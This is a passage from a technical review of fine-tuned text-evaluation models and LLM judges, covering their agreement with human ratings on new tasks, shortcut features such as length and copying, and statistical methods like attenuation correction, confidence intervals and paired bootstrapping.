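Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *INSTRUCTSCORE*, trained LLaMA, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, to write an error report instead of a grade. They used no human ratings. GPT-4 took a correct sentence and a list of errors to introduce, wrote a damaged version, and explained each error. It also paraphrased the original sentence to serve as the reference. The trained model lists the errors it finds in a text, and the score is

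score = −5 · (major errors) − 1 · (minor errors).

A text with one major and two minor errors scores −7. In a further round of training, the model wrote several reports on each real output. GPT-4 checked them for faults, such as quoting words that weren't in the text, and the model trained on the best ones. This raised people's ratings of the reports from 0.773 to 0.879, but the scores' correlation with human ratings barely changed.

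InstructScore is really four models, one for each kind of input, so it tests breadth less directly than X-Eval does. The training covered translation, data-to-text, image captions and sentences about everyday situations. The held-out test was BAGEL, the collection of restaurant descriptions. These are Pearson correlations:

| Scorer | Chinese-English translation | Data-to-text (WebNLG) | Image captions | BAGEL (held out) |
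| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InstructScore | 0.519 | 0.590 | 0.346 | 0.342 |
| BLEURT | 0.430 | 0.635 | 0.351 | 0.323 |
| BERTScore | 0.376 | 0.504 | 0.246 | 0.282 |
| BARTScore | 0.249 | 0.568 | 0.222 | 0.207 |

InstructScore came first on BAGEL, but it led BLEURT by only 0.019 on a test of 202 texts, which means little. BAGEL also resembles WebNLG, since both turn structured facts into sentences. Results on tasks further from InstructScore's training are less impressive. Kartáč and colleagues list its Spearman correlations as 0.258 on SummEval, compared with 0.231 for BERTScore, and 0.241 on Topical-Chat, compared with 0.273 for BERTScore.

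### Themis

In *Themis*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2024) gathered 58 sets of human ratings, covering about 500,000 texts from nine tasks, including summarisation, dialogue, data-to-text and paraphrasing. GPT-4 graded each text ten times and explained its grades. They then selected about 67,000 training examples, preferring those where GPT-4's grades were consistent and matched the human ratings, and trained Llama-3-8B to write a short analysis followed by a grade. Finally, they trained it to prefer analyses that led to the right grade.

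Themis doesn't use reference texts. The first six tests below use new datasets for tasks that were in its training. The last row averages the results for ten qualities across two tasks that weren't: writing long answers to questions and following instructions. All figures are Spearman correlations.

| Test | Themis | GPT-4, prompted | UniEval | BARTScore, no reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
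| SummEval | 0.553 | 0.511 | 0.474 | 0.329 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.725 | 0.746 | 0.577 | 0.086 |
| SFRES and SFHOT | 0.333 | 0.320 | 0.282 | 0.208 |
| QAGS, factual consistency | 0.684 | 0.637 | – | 0.425 |
| Stories | 0.551 | 0.473 | – | 0.350 |
| Chinese-English translation | 0.405 | 0.437 | – | 0.118 |
| Two held-out tasks | 0.545 | 0.442 | – | 0.135 |

Themis's scores matched human ratings about as well on held-out tasks as on the tasks it was trained on, where its average agreement was 0.542. Its lead over GPT-4 grew from 0.02 on the training tasks to 0.10 on the held-out ones.

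That lead comes almost entirely from one of the two tasks. On the task that people rated on clarity, completeness, correctness, politeness and relevance, Themis averaged 0.466 and GPT-4 0.455, while Auto-J, a narrower judge, beat both with 0.498. On the other, which people rated on qualities such as factual accuracy and simple language, Themis averaged 0.624, GPT-4 0.428 and Auto-J 0.137. The paper's text and its table disagree about which task is which. Hu and colleagues don't report a result for untuned Llama-3, so it isn't clear how much of the agreement on new tasks came from the training.

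Themis also mixes up qualities, as other LLM judges do. When Hu and colleagues damaged one quality of a text, Themis's ratings of the other qualities fell by 0.79 points on average. That was a smaller drop than GPT-4's (0.98) or Prometheus's (1.27), but ideally the ratings would hardly have changed.

### OpeNLGauge

Kartáč and colleagues did test the untuned model. They had five large open models, with 27 to 123 billion parameters, mark the errors in outputs from over a hundred systems and grade each output. A sixth model merged the error lists. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 38,000 of these evaluations, covering summaries, data descriptions, dialogue, stories and answers to questions. They call the tuned model the small version of OpeNLGauge, and they used no human ratings to train it.

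Their tests use seven datasets from five tasks. One of the tasks, rewriting sentences in simpler English, wasn't in the training data. Neither was groundedness, one of the dialogue qualities. These are Pearson correlations from some of the tests:

| Test | New to OpeNLGauge | Untuned Llama | OpeNLGauge, 8B | Another scorer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QAGS, factual consistency | texts | 0.247 | 0.638 | UniEval, 0.572 |
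| Stories | texts | 0.167 | 0.482 | BARTScore, 0.462 |
| Topical-Chat, other three qualities | texts | 0.287 | 0.558 | GPT-4, 0.757 |
| Topical-Chat, groundedness | quality | 0.374 | 0.485 | GPT-4, 0.810 |
| Text simplification | task | 0.405 | 0.789 | LENS, 0.737 |

Tuning improved OpeNLGauge least on the new quality (by 0.111). On the new task it improved by 0.384, about as much as on factual consistency, whereas X-Eval had gained least on its new task. OpeNLGauge even had a higher average than LENS, a metric designed for simplification. LENS was slightly better on fluency and simplicity, but OpeNLGauge was better at judging whether the meaning had been preserved (0.851 against 0.662).

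Simplification is a fairly easy test. The scorer compares a text with its source, as it does for summaries, and "meaning preservation" is close to the faithfulness and consistency it learned to grade. Even BERTScore reaches 0.644 on these texts. Some of the gain may also come from learning a finer scale, since OpeNLGauge grades from 0 to 100 in steps of five.

The explanations transferred less well than the scores. Five annotators checked error reports on 40 basketball game summaries, a subject that wasn't in the training data. Of the errors OpeNLGauge reported, 72% were real problems, but only 39% of its explanations were fully correct. For the ensemble of large models, the figures were 83% and 63%.

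### OmniScore's tasks aren't new

In *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge*, Alam, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) designed OmniScore to be cheaper and more repeatable than a language-model judge. It is a family of encoders with fewer than a billion parameters that output only four scores, for informativeness, clarity, plausibility and faithfulness. They trained the encoders on about 539,000 texts in 107 languages that GPT-4.1 had graded. The input doesn't name the task, which should push the models to rely on signs of quality that several tasks share.

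The test set has 8,617 human-rated texts in six languages, covering question answering, translation, summarisation, paraphrasing and headlines. The training data includes all five tasks, with texts from the same collections. The results can therefore show that a small encoder works on new examples of familiar tasks, but not that it works on a new task. Leaving headlines out of the training data, for instance, would have tested that.

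GPT-4.1's grades may also not match the ones people would give. GPT-4.1 gave the training summaries an average of 1.62 out of 5 for informativeness, while people gave the test summaries 4.24. The two sets contain different texts and languages, but such a large gap suggests that GPT-4.1 graded much more strictly than people did.

### A familiar task in a new format

Even a judge trained on several tasks can fail when only the format changes. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model that reads both images and text. The six training datasets contained yes/no questions about a single image: whether it is safe, whether it matches a description, and whether it looks natural, plausible and technically sound.

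One judge learned by supervised fine-tuning. The other learned by reinforcement learning. For each question, it wrote 20 responses, each with some reasoning followed by a verdict, and each response earned

reward = (1 − α) · (1 if the verdict is correct) + α · (1 if the format is correct).

If α is 0.1 (a made-up value), a response in the right format scores 1 if its verdict is correct and 0.1 if it is wrong. Training then makes responses that score above the group's average more likely.

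The researchers tested both judges on picking the safer of two images or the one that better matches a description. The figures are macro-F1 scores, which give equal weight to both possible answers even if one is rarer.

| Judge | Six training tasks, average | Matching a description, pairs | Safety, pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untuned | 67.3 | 59.4 | 73.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.9 | 55.8 | 49.4 |
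| Reinforcement learning | 79.7 | 60.6 | 82.2 |

The two trained judges were equally good on their training tasks. The supervised judge was better at judging the safety of single images (89.5% against 85.2%), but on pairs its safety score fell to 49.4%, about chance. Wu and colleagues conclude that supervised training led the judge to memorise the prompt format, while reinforcement learning taught the other judge the underlying criteria.

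The results fit that explanation, but the two judges differed in their prompts as well as their training method. The supervised judge's training prompts asked for a one-word answer, while the reinforcement-learning judge's asked for reasoning first. Writing out reasoning may help a judge handle a second image however it was trained. To separate the two effects, Wu and colleagues would have needed a supervised judge trained on written reasoning, or a reinforcement-learning judge that answers in one word.

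The paper also doesn't report how well judges trained on a single task compared pairs, so it doesn't show whether training on many tasks helped there. The failure may be partly avoidable. Prometheus did much better at comparing two answers when it graded each one separately, and the supervised image judge might have as well.

### How much does breadth contribute?

A direct test would train two copies of the same model on equal numbers of examples, one copy on a single task and the other on many, then compare them on a new task. None of these studies does that. The closest comparison, between X-Eval and UniEval on data descriptions, shows only a small advantage for training on more tasks.

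Using several types of training exercise may matter as well as using many tasks. When Liu and colleagues left the ranking exercises out of X-Eval's first stage, its correlation on data descriptions fell from 0.295 to 0.252. Leaving out the grading exercises kept that correlation about the same (0.300), but it lowered the average over all the tests more than leaving out any other type.

For Themis, the choice of examples mattered more than their number. Its average on the familiar tasks was 0.476 with 67,000 randomly chosen examples and only 0.493 with the whole collection, which is over seven times as large. The full method reached 0.542. The base model mattered about as much. With Llama-2-7B in place of Llama-3-8B, the average was 0.478, and with the larger Llama-2-13B it was 0.500. Hu and colleagues ran these comparisons on familiar tasks, so the same factors may not matter equally on new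 ones.

A smaller model is sometimes the better choice. On simplification, the small OpeNLGauge agreed with people more closely than any of the five much larger models that supplied its training grades. The best of those five reached 0.776, and only their combined score beat OpeNLGauge, at 0.825. Learning from several graders probably averaged out some of their individual mistakes.

How well a scorer does on a new task seems to depend heavily on how similar that task is to its training tasks, and most of the held-out tasks are fairly similar. On the hotel and restaurant descriptions, Themis and OpeNLGauge had both trained on data-to-text, yet their correlations (0.333 and 0.315) were barely higher than X-Eval's 0.303 and UniEval's 0.282. Training on that task apparently adds little if a scorer can already compare two texts and recognise fluent English. None of these studies holds out a task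 as different as maths, where UniEval did poorly.

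## Why does agreement with people fall outside the training task?

Most of the drops in agreement described so far could have several causes. Four recur, and researchers can test for each one.

| Cause | Sign |
| --- | --- |
| A shortcut stops tracking quality | The scorer follows a surface feature more closely than it follows people, and it fails on texts that are alike in that feature |
| A word such as "relevance" means something else | The scores agree better with people's ratings of a different quality than with ratings of the quality they are named after |
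| The input has an unfamiliar length or form | Harmless rewording or reformatting changes the scores, and agreement recovers when the input goes back to its familiar form |
| The test covers a different mix of systems | Agreement changes when researchers drop or reweight systems, although the texts and ratings stay the same |

### How a shortcut fails while the scorer stays the same

Suppose a scorer's output F mixes true quality Q with a shortcut S, such as length:

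F = aQ + bS.

Q and S both have a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is r. The covariance of F with Q is then a + br, and the variance of F is a² + b² + 2abr, so

corr(F, Q) = (a + br) / √(a² + b² + 2abr).

With a = 0.3 and b = 0.9, the scorer depends mostly on the shortcut:

| Correlation of shortcut with quality, r | Scorer's correlation with quality | Scorer's correlation with shortcut |
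| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| −0.2 | 0.13 | 0.94 |

The first row could be news summaries, where longer ones tend to cover more. The second could be a task where length makes no difference, and the third a task where people slightly prefer short answers. The scorer is the same in all three. Swapping its weights (a = 0.9, b = 0.3) would lower its agreement with quality only slightly, from 0.98 to 0.94.

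The model also shows why training produces shortcuts. If S were random noise, the scorer's correlation with quality would be 0.32 on every task. Using the shortcut more than doubles this correlation on training data where r is 0.6.

### Word overlap in summaries

Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, looked for shortcuts in published scorers. They call a feature a spurious correlate if it correlates with human ratings on the usual evaluation data but not on a carefully constructed test set. A scorer is spuriously correlated with the feature if, on that test set, it no longer agrees with people but still correlates with the feature. The lower rows of the table above show this pattern. Their example is a dialogue test made up of professional replies and ungrammatical nonsense, on which a grammar checker would appear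 to be excellent at judging dialogue.

For summaries, they measured copying with two metrics from *Newsroom*, coverage and density. Coverage is the fraction of a summary's words that belong to passages shared with the article. Density is the sum of the squared lengths of those passages, divided by the number of words in the summary, so long copied passages count for more. If a ten-word summary shares one passage of three words and another of four, its coverage is 0.7 and its density is (9 + 16)/10 = 2.5. A single shared passage of seven words would give the same coverage but a density of 4.9.

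Durmus and colleagues tested two consistency checkers, FactCC and DAE, on the SummEval ratings. DAE checks whether the article supports each grammatical link between words in the summary. For single summaries, FactCC's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.36 with human ratings and 0.59 with density, while DAE's had correlations of 0.38 and 0.76. Density agreed with human ratings about as well as DAE did and significantly better than FactCC did.

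DAE may measure more than copying. If density's correlation with human ratings is also about 0.38, a noisy copy of density that correlates with it at 0.76 should correlate with human ratings at about 0.76 × 0.38 = 0.29. DAE does somewhat better than that. A high correlation is also easier to reach with density than with human ratings, because density is exact and the ratings are noisy.

FactCC's training data may have encouraged the shortcut. Many of its incorrect examples were article sentences with a word or two changed, which breaks up the copied passage. A fully copied ten-word sentence has a density of 10, but changing its fifth word leaves copied passages of four and five words and lowers the density to 4.1. Some of the correct examples were paraphrases, which should have weakened the link between copying and correctness.

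### Length and perplexity in dialogue

Durmus and colleagues also tested three scorers of dialogue replies:

- DialogRPT learned to predict upvotes and replies on Reddit.
- MAUDE learned to tell real replies from damaged or unsuitable ones.
- USL-H combines separate scores for three aspects of a reply.

They compared these with the reply's length and perplexity, neither of which takes the conversation into account. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is according to the language model GPT-2.

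| Dataset | Scorer | Correlation with people | With perplexity | With length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PersonaChat | DialogRPT | −0.033 | −0.017 | 0.086 |
| PersonaChat | MAUDE | 0.303 | 0.373 | −0.089 |
| PersonaChat | USL-H | 0.496 | 0.092 | 0.506 |
| TopicalChat | DialogRPT | 0.117 | −0.011 | 0.272 |
| TopicalChat | MAUDE | 0.135 | 0.243 | −0.191 |
| TopicalChat | USL-H | 0.318 | 0.037 | 0.359 |
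| DailyDialog | DialogRPT | 0.025 | −0.182 | 0.359 |
| DailyDialog | MAUDE | −0.074 | −0.076 | 0.102 |
| DailyDialog | USL-H | 0.094 | 0.048 | −0.208 |

In every row, the scorer correlates more strongly with perplexity or length than with people's ratings, though sometimes only slightly. On TopicalChat, a simple combination of perplexity and length agreed with people significantly better than any of the three scorers did. On PersonaChat, the combination agreed with people almost as well as USL-H did, and on DailyDialog, perplexity alone did as well as USL-H.

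USL-H tends to give higher scores to longer replies on PersonaChat and to shorter ones on DailyDialog, so length can't have a fixed effect on its scores. The scores may instead depend on another property that is more common in longer replies on PersonaChat and in shorter ones on DailyDialog.

The results were similar for groundedness, meaning whether a reply follows from a Wikipedia passage. USL-H's scores had a correlation of 0.298 with people's ratings and 0.515 with density. MNLI+Adv, a scorer trained on deliberately altered evidence, had correlations of 0.373 with people's ratings and 0.514 with density. Coverage and density both agreed with people better than either scorer did.

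### Strong systems, and a correction

Developers usually need to compare good systems with each other. Durmus and colleagues therefore selected the SummEval systems with a human consistency score above 4.5 out of 5 and a density below 30. These systems write accurate summaries largely in their own words. The table shows how often each scorer ranked two systems in the same order as people did.

| Scorer | All pairs of systems | Pairs of accurate, low-copying systems |
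| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | 56.5% | 26.6% |
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| FactCC retrained on the Electra model | 77.9% | 27.7% |
| The same, with density removed | 85.3% | 59.2% |

Among the strong systems, density and both published checkers did worse than guessing. These systems are close in quality, which would pull the measures' accuracy towards 50% but not below it. The lower figures suggest that, within this group, systems that copy more tend to be less accurate. The group contains only some of the 16 systems, though, so a few pairs could change the figures a lot.

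The last row shows their correction, a checker trained on FactCC's data with a second output that predicts density from the model's internal representation of the text. Training adjusts the representation to make this prediction harder, which removes information about copying. The checker's correlation with density fell to 0.28. Its accuracy on strong systems was 59.2%, up from 27.7% for the same Electra model without this step, but it still puts about four in ten pairs in the wrong order.

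Removing one shortcut may also increase a scorer's reliance on another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a chat model to maximize a reward model's score minus a penalty for length. The answers became shorter, but also more overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change. They reviewed 30 published works on such corrections and found none with enough evidence to rule out a shift to another shortcut. They also proved that tests on a fixed set of texts can't rule it out, but the proof concerns scorers used to train a generator, so it applies less directly to a checker that only ranks finished summaries.

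### Scorers that can't judge the text

Sentinel metrics are another way to test for shortcuts. They are scorers that receive too little information to judge a translation properly, so a fair comparison of metrics should rank them near the bottom. Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, trained three of them on WMT ratings. One receives only the translation, another only the source sentence, and the third only the reference. The first can still judge fluency, but the other two never receive the translation they score, so any agreement with people has to come from shortcuts.

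The table gives their ranks on Chinese-English translation at WMT 2023, by segment-level Pearson correlation. Scorers without a significant difference share a rank.

| Scorer | All translations pooled | Compared within each source sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| XCOMET ensemble | 1 | 2 |
| Sentinel, translation only | 3 | 11 |
| Sentinel, source only | 4 | 14 (last) |
| Sentinel, reference only | 5 | 14 (last) |
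| GEMBA-MQM (prompted GPT-4) | 7 | 1 |
| CometKiwi | 7 | 3 |
| COMET | 9 | 4 |
| BLEU | 19 | 11 |

A scorer that receives only the source sentence predicted human ratings better than COMET when the researchers pooled translations of all the source sentences. Difficult sentences tend to get worse translations, so estimating difficulty predicts part of the ratings. The scorer can't distinguish between translations of the same sentence, because it gives them all the same score.

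Gao and colleagues found that pooling all texts gave the most stable rankings of scorers, but those rankings may be stable partly because they keep rewarding the same shortcut. Comparing summaries article by article would remove shortcuts based on the article, but not those based on density, since summaries of the same article can copy different amounts. Rankings also depend on the agreement measure. On WMT 2024 data in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025), the source-only sentinel ranked 25th under three measures and 13th under a fourth.

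The leading scorers may use the same shortcuts. XCOMET's scores correlated more strongly with those of the source-only sentinel (0.750) than with human ratings (0.650). Perrella and colleagues acknowledge that XCOMET and the sentinel have similar designs and training data, which raises the correlation between them. Even a perfect scorer would correlate with sentence difficulty to some extent, because difficult sentences get worse translations.

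### The same word for a different quality

A scorer can also fail because people in the new task are rating something different from what people rated in the summaries. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) describes a review of 165 papers that together used 204 names for qualities of text. The reviewers reduced these to 71 distinct criteria, 15 of which had been called "fluency". Of 478 human evaluations of a quality, 279 did not define it.

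The same rating label can refer to different qualities, particularly in dialogue. According to *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021), half of the "coherence" ratings in chatbot studies really measure relevance, consistency or whether a reply fits the context. In SummEval, "relevance" means selecting the important content, but in the controlled-generation data that Ni'mah and colleagues used, it means matching a set topic or sentiment. A model could therefore measure SummEval's relevance perfectly and still disagree with ratings of topic fit.

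A researcher can check for this cause by comparing the model's scores with people's ratings of every quality in the new dataset. If a "coherence" score correlates best with the relevance ratings, the label is probably the problem. This check works only when people's ratings of the two qualities differ enough to tell them apart.

### Unfamiliar length and form

XCOMET almost never scored translations longer than 400 characters above 0.9, although human raters judged many of them perfect or nearly so. Longer translations contain more errors on average, so a test on ordinary data can hide this bias. The bias would do more damage on a task where good texts are usually long.

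Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested how wording affects consistency checkers. They took summaries with factual errors and compared human corrections of the errors with GPT-4 rewordings that should leave the facts unchanged. UniEval and MiniCheck, a checker fine-tuned on artificial data, often lowered their scores after harmless changes to how a sentence expresses a negative. One such edit changed "mistakenly believed" the test was on a certain day to "did not realize" it was on another. Adding a random sentence from the source raised most checkers' scores about as much as correcting the error did, or more.

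Errors of form are sometimes easy to fix, as when Prometheus graded two answers separately instead of comparing them directly.

### A different mix of systems

How well a metric performs can depend on which systems are tested, as the Newsroom ratings show. Ni'mah and colleagues found that people gave extractive systems, which copy sentences, an average of 3.85 and abstractive systems, which reword them, 2.5. BLEU tends to give copied text high scores and reworded text scores near zero, so it separated the systems better than the other metrics, including UniEval.

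A scorer can do well in such a test just by distinguishing extractive systems from abstractive ones. Suppose people rate three extractive systems 4.0, 3.85 and 3.7, and three abstractive ones 2.7, 2.5 and 2.3. A scorer that gives 1 to every extractive system and 0 to every abstractive one has a Pearson correlation of 0.98 with these ratings. But it can't rank the systems within either group, so it is useless if all the new systems are abstractive.

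This could also explain why BARTScore agrees less with human ratings on Newsroom after summary tuning. Plain BART was trained to reproduce its input, so it probably gives high scores to copied sentences, which matched the human ratings here. Tuning on shortened, reworded highlights would weaken that tendency.

The same effect appears in machine translation. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) cites WMT results in which leading metrics had correlations of up to 0.9 with human ratings across many systems, but in some cases had negative correlations when only the four best systems were compared.

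The mix of systems being compared also affects which quality an overall rating reflects. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) splits WMT error scores into adequacy (whether a translation keeps the meaning) and fluency. The overall score is roughly the sum of the two, so the one that varies more between systems has more influence on the ranking. Across five test sets, adequacy had an average variance of 0.36 and fluency 0.12. The overall ranking agreed with adequacy on 96% of pairs of systems and with fluency on 76%. For artificial systems built to differ mainly in fluency, the figures were 62% and 82%. A scorer that is good at detecting lost meaning would therefore look worse when tested on the artificial systems.

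To control this effect, Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, give real systems different weights. They measure the balance as

β = variance of adequacy / (variance of adequacy + variance of fluency).

Shayegh and colleagues report variances that give β = 0.31/(0.31 + 0.06) = 0.84 for English-German translation in 2023 and 0.24/(0.24 + 0.11) = 0.69 in 2024. Each test includes only a small, filtered sample of systems, so these values may not be typical of the systems a developer wants to compare.

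### Which causes come from fine-tuning?

A change in the mix of systems being scored affects every scorer, even an untrained one such as BLEU. Any scorer can also fail when a quality means something different in the new task, but fine-tuning makes this more likely because it ties the quality's name to one set of ratings. A prompted model can be given a new definition, although it may not follow it. Fine-tuning also ties a scorer to the lengths and formats in its training data.

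Fine-tuning affects shortcuts most, because training on human ratings rewards a model for using any feature that helps to predict them. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made pairs of answers that differed mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. On average, these features correlated at −0.12 with people's preferences and +0.36 with a trained reward model's. Some of the bias was already in the training data, where raters had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two used it. On the new jargon pairs, the reward models disagreed with the majority of raters more than half the time, so training may have turned a slight imbalance into a strong preference.

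Extra training pairs, in which the answer with the unwanted feature loses, reduced average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% but increased it for lists and flattery. The study has no results for the models before reward training, so it can't show how much of the bias that training added.

The sentinel results give only weak support to the idea that untuned scorers avoid shortcuts. Perrella and colleagues point out that GEMBA-MQM, which uses GPT-4 without tuning on ratings, rose from seventh to first when they compared translations of the same sentence. But CometKiwi, which is tuned on ratings, also rose, from seventh to third.

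Models not tuned as scorers also use shortcuts. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, three commercial language models chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Ramprasad and Wallace found that GPT-4o-mini was the most robust to harmless edits of the checkers they tested, but it sometimes relied on information from its training instead of the source. When the source contradicted well-known facts, it scored an unsupported but true summary above a supported one in about 3% of cases. With accurate sources, it made the equivalent mistake in 0.2% of cases.

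In some cases, a judge that follows a shortcut still has the information it needs to choose correctly. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 open models on questions where the answer that looks better is worse. The judges agreed with people only 45.6% of the time, although their median accuracy on an easy set was 89%. A small classifier trained on the judges' internal activations reached 84.6%, which fell to 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features. Some of the remaining accuracy may come from features the researchers didn't measure, but the classifier reached only 50.7% with shuffled labels.

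## What does a failure on another task prove, and how should a borrowed scorer be tested?

UniEval's scores had a correlation of 0.006 with human ratings on controlled generation. Such a result has at least four possible explanations, with different consequences for using the scorer on the new task or on summaries.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Trust in the scorer on summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
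| It never measured the quality | It also fails on summaries where length, copying or another shortcut no longer goes with quality | should fall sharply |
| It measures the quality only in conditions like its training | It detects damage in summaries but misses the same damage in the new texts | can stay about the same |
| People rated something different | On the same texts, it agrees with one set of ratings but not with another | can stay the same |
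| The test is too noisy | Raters disagree with each other, the sample is small, or even good scorers do badly | can stay the same |

Only evidence from summaries can confirm that a scorer never measured a given quality in summaries. Dai and colleagues cite an example from Ernst and colleagues' study. On SummEval, metrics that compare summaries with a reference correlate well with ratings of fluency and consistency. Yet they fail to detect when someone puts every verb in a summary into its dictionary form, or replaces every person's name with another name from the article.

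How much a failure elsewhere should lower trust depends on how likely a valid scorer was to fail the same test. Suppose a developer is 70% sure that a scorer measures coherence in summaries and doesn't just follow a shortcut. On a distant task, a valid scorer might fail 40% of the time and a shortcut-follower 80% (all these numbers are invented). After a failure, the developer should be

0.7 × 0.4 / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 54% sure.

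On a close task, such as summaries from another news site, a valid scorer might fail only 10% of the time and one that relies on a shortcut 60%. The same calculation then gives a 28% chance that a scorer that fails is valid, so failing on another site's summaries is much stronger evidence against the scorer than failing on maths problems.

### The same summaries, rated in four ways

Different instructions to raters can make a scorer appear to fail even when the task and texts stay the same. For a dataset called RoSE, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, had crowd workers rate 12 systems' summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles in four ways:

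- Summary alone: workers rated how good the summary seemed, without reading the article.
- With the article: they rated how well the summary captured the article's key points.
- With the reference: they rated how similar its content was to a human-written summary.
- Fact counting: as in REALSumm, they marked which of the reference's facts the summary contained.

The first three used a scale from 1 to 5. The fact-counting score is the share of facts present, with a penalty for summaries longer than the reference. For a summary of s words and a reference of r words,

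score = share of facts · exp(min(0, (1 − s/r)/2)).

If a 75-word summary contains six of the ten facts in a 50-word reference, the penalty factor is exp(−0.25), or 0.78, and the score is 0.47.

The table shows how well several scorers ranked the 12 systems, measured by Kendall correlation with each set of ratings. The Lite³Pyramid metric automates fact counting.

| Scorer | Summary alone | With the article | With the reference | Fact counting |
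| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROUGE-1 | −0.061 | −0.212 | 0.840 | 0.636 |
| BARTScore tuned on summaries, both directions | −0.030 | −0.121 | 0.656 | 0.364 |
| BARTScore tuned on summaries, output to reference | 0.545 | 0.455 | −0.076 | 0.212 |
| UniEval, relevance | −0.061 | −0.212 | 0.656 | 0.394 |
| Lite³Pyramid | 0.576 | 0.667 | −0.168 | 0.121 |
| Length of the summary | 0.576 | 0.727 | −0.473 | −0.182 |

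UniEval's relevance score agreed well with human ratings when raters compared summaries with the reference (0.656), but slightly disagreed when raters compared them with the article (−0.212). UniEval was trained on this same news corpus, so a change of task or subject can't explain the difference. Anyone who had collected only the article-based ratings would have concluded that the scorer didn't work.

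Length explains much of the pattern. Workers who read the article preferred longer summaries, which have room for more of its content. Workers who had the reference gave longer summaries lower ratings, presumably because the extra material made them less similar to the reference. BARTScore's output-to-reference direction penalises omissions, so it also favours longer summaries. It and the two-way average agree with opposite groups of raters.

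The ratings themselves may be partly at fault. Across systems, ratings made with the article had a Pearson correlation of 0.926 with ratings made without it. Liu and colleagues also found that, among four workers examined individually, a worker's ratings with the article correlated at 0.404 with their own ratings without it, but only at 0.188 with other workers' ratings with it. The workers may have rated summaries by personal preference, even though the instructions asked about coverage. If so, a scorer whose scores differ from theirs isn't necessarily measuring coverage badly.

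Twelve systems are too few for precise estimates, so the exact correlations matter less than the changes of sign. Liu and colleagues recommend testing reference-based metrics only against reference-based ratings. That is a sensible way to find out what a metric measures, but a developer whose users never see a reference needs scores that match those users' judgements. For that developer, a correlation of −0.212 is a real failure.

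### Noisy ratings and small samples

Even when raters answer the right question, their disagreement lowers the correlation that any scorer can reach. The size of this effect, called attenuation, depends on the reliability of the ratings, which is the share of their variation that isn't noise. If a scorer always gives the same text the same score,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the ratings).

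A true correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.45 if the reliability of the ratings is 0.8, and 0.32 if it is 0.4. A scorer that worked equally well on summaries and dialogue could therefore seem much worse on dialogue just because the dialogue ratings were noisier.

Adding raters helps. If one rater's reliability is p, the average of k raters has a reliability of

kp / (1 + (k − 1)p).

In RoSE, agreement between the workers who read the article was 0.22 on Krippendorff's alpha. If we take that as a rough estimate of one worker's reliability, the average of three workers' scores has a reliability of 0.46, which would reduce a true correlation of 0.5 to 0.34. With ten workers, the reliability would be 0.74 and the observed correlation 0.43. Fact counting needs fewer workers because agreement on it was about 0.76.

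A small sample makes the result uncertain in both directions. To estimate a 95% confidence interval for a Pearson correlation r from n texts, convert it to

z = ½ · ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)),

add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3), and convert the two results back. For an observed correlation of 0.30, this gives:

| Independent texts or systems | 95% interval |
| --- | --- |
| 12 | −0.33 to 0.75 |
| 50 | 0.02 to 0.53 |
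| 80 | 0.09 to 0.49 |
| 200 | 0.17 to 0.42 |

With 50 texts, 0.30 could come from a scorer that is nearly useless or from one that is better than most in the published tests. The calculation assumes that the texts are independent. Two hundred replies to ten prompts contain less information than 200 replies to 200 prompts, so their interval should be wider.

### Comparing two scorers on the same texts

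A developer usually wants to know whether the borrowed scorer is better than a cheaper one. Comparing their two confidence intervals isn't a good way to find out, because both scorers face the same easy and hard texts, so their correlations tend to rise and fall together from sample to sample. Paired bootstrapping takes this into account:

1. From the n rated texts, draw n at random, putting each one back after drawing it. With five texts, A to E, one draw might be A, A, C, D, E.
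2. Keep each text's human rating and both scores together, and calculate the two correlations on the drawn texts.
3. Subtract one correlation from the other.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

As an invented example, say the borrowed scorer reaches 0.30, text length reaches 0.22, and the range for the difference runs from −0.04 to 0.20. Because that range includes zero, the sample doesn't show that the scorer is better than counting words. If several texts answer the same prompt, each draw should take whole prompts rather than individual texts.

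Liu and colleagues used paired bootstrapping to compare summarisation systems. To compare metrics, they chose a permutation test, which randomly swaps the two metrics' scores and checks how often the difference is as large as the observed one. Earlier research had found that this test detects real differences between metrics more often.

Either method can miss a real difference if the sample is small. When two summarisation systems were one or two ROUGE points apart, human ratings of 100 articles had only about a 20% chance of showing a significant difference. With 500 articles, the chance was about 50%.

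### What a baseline can and can't correct

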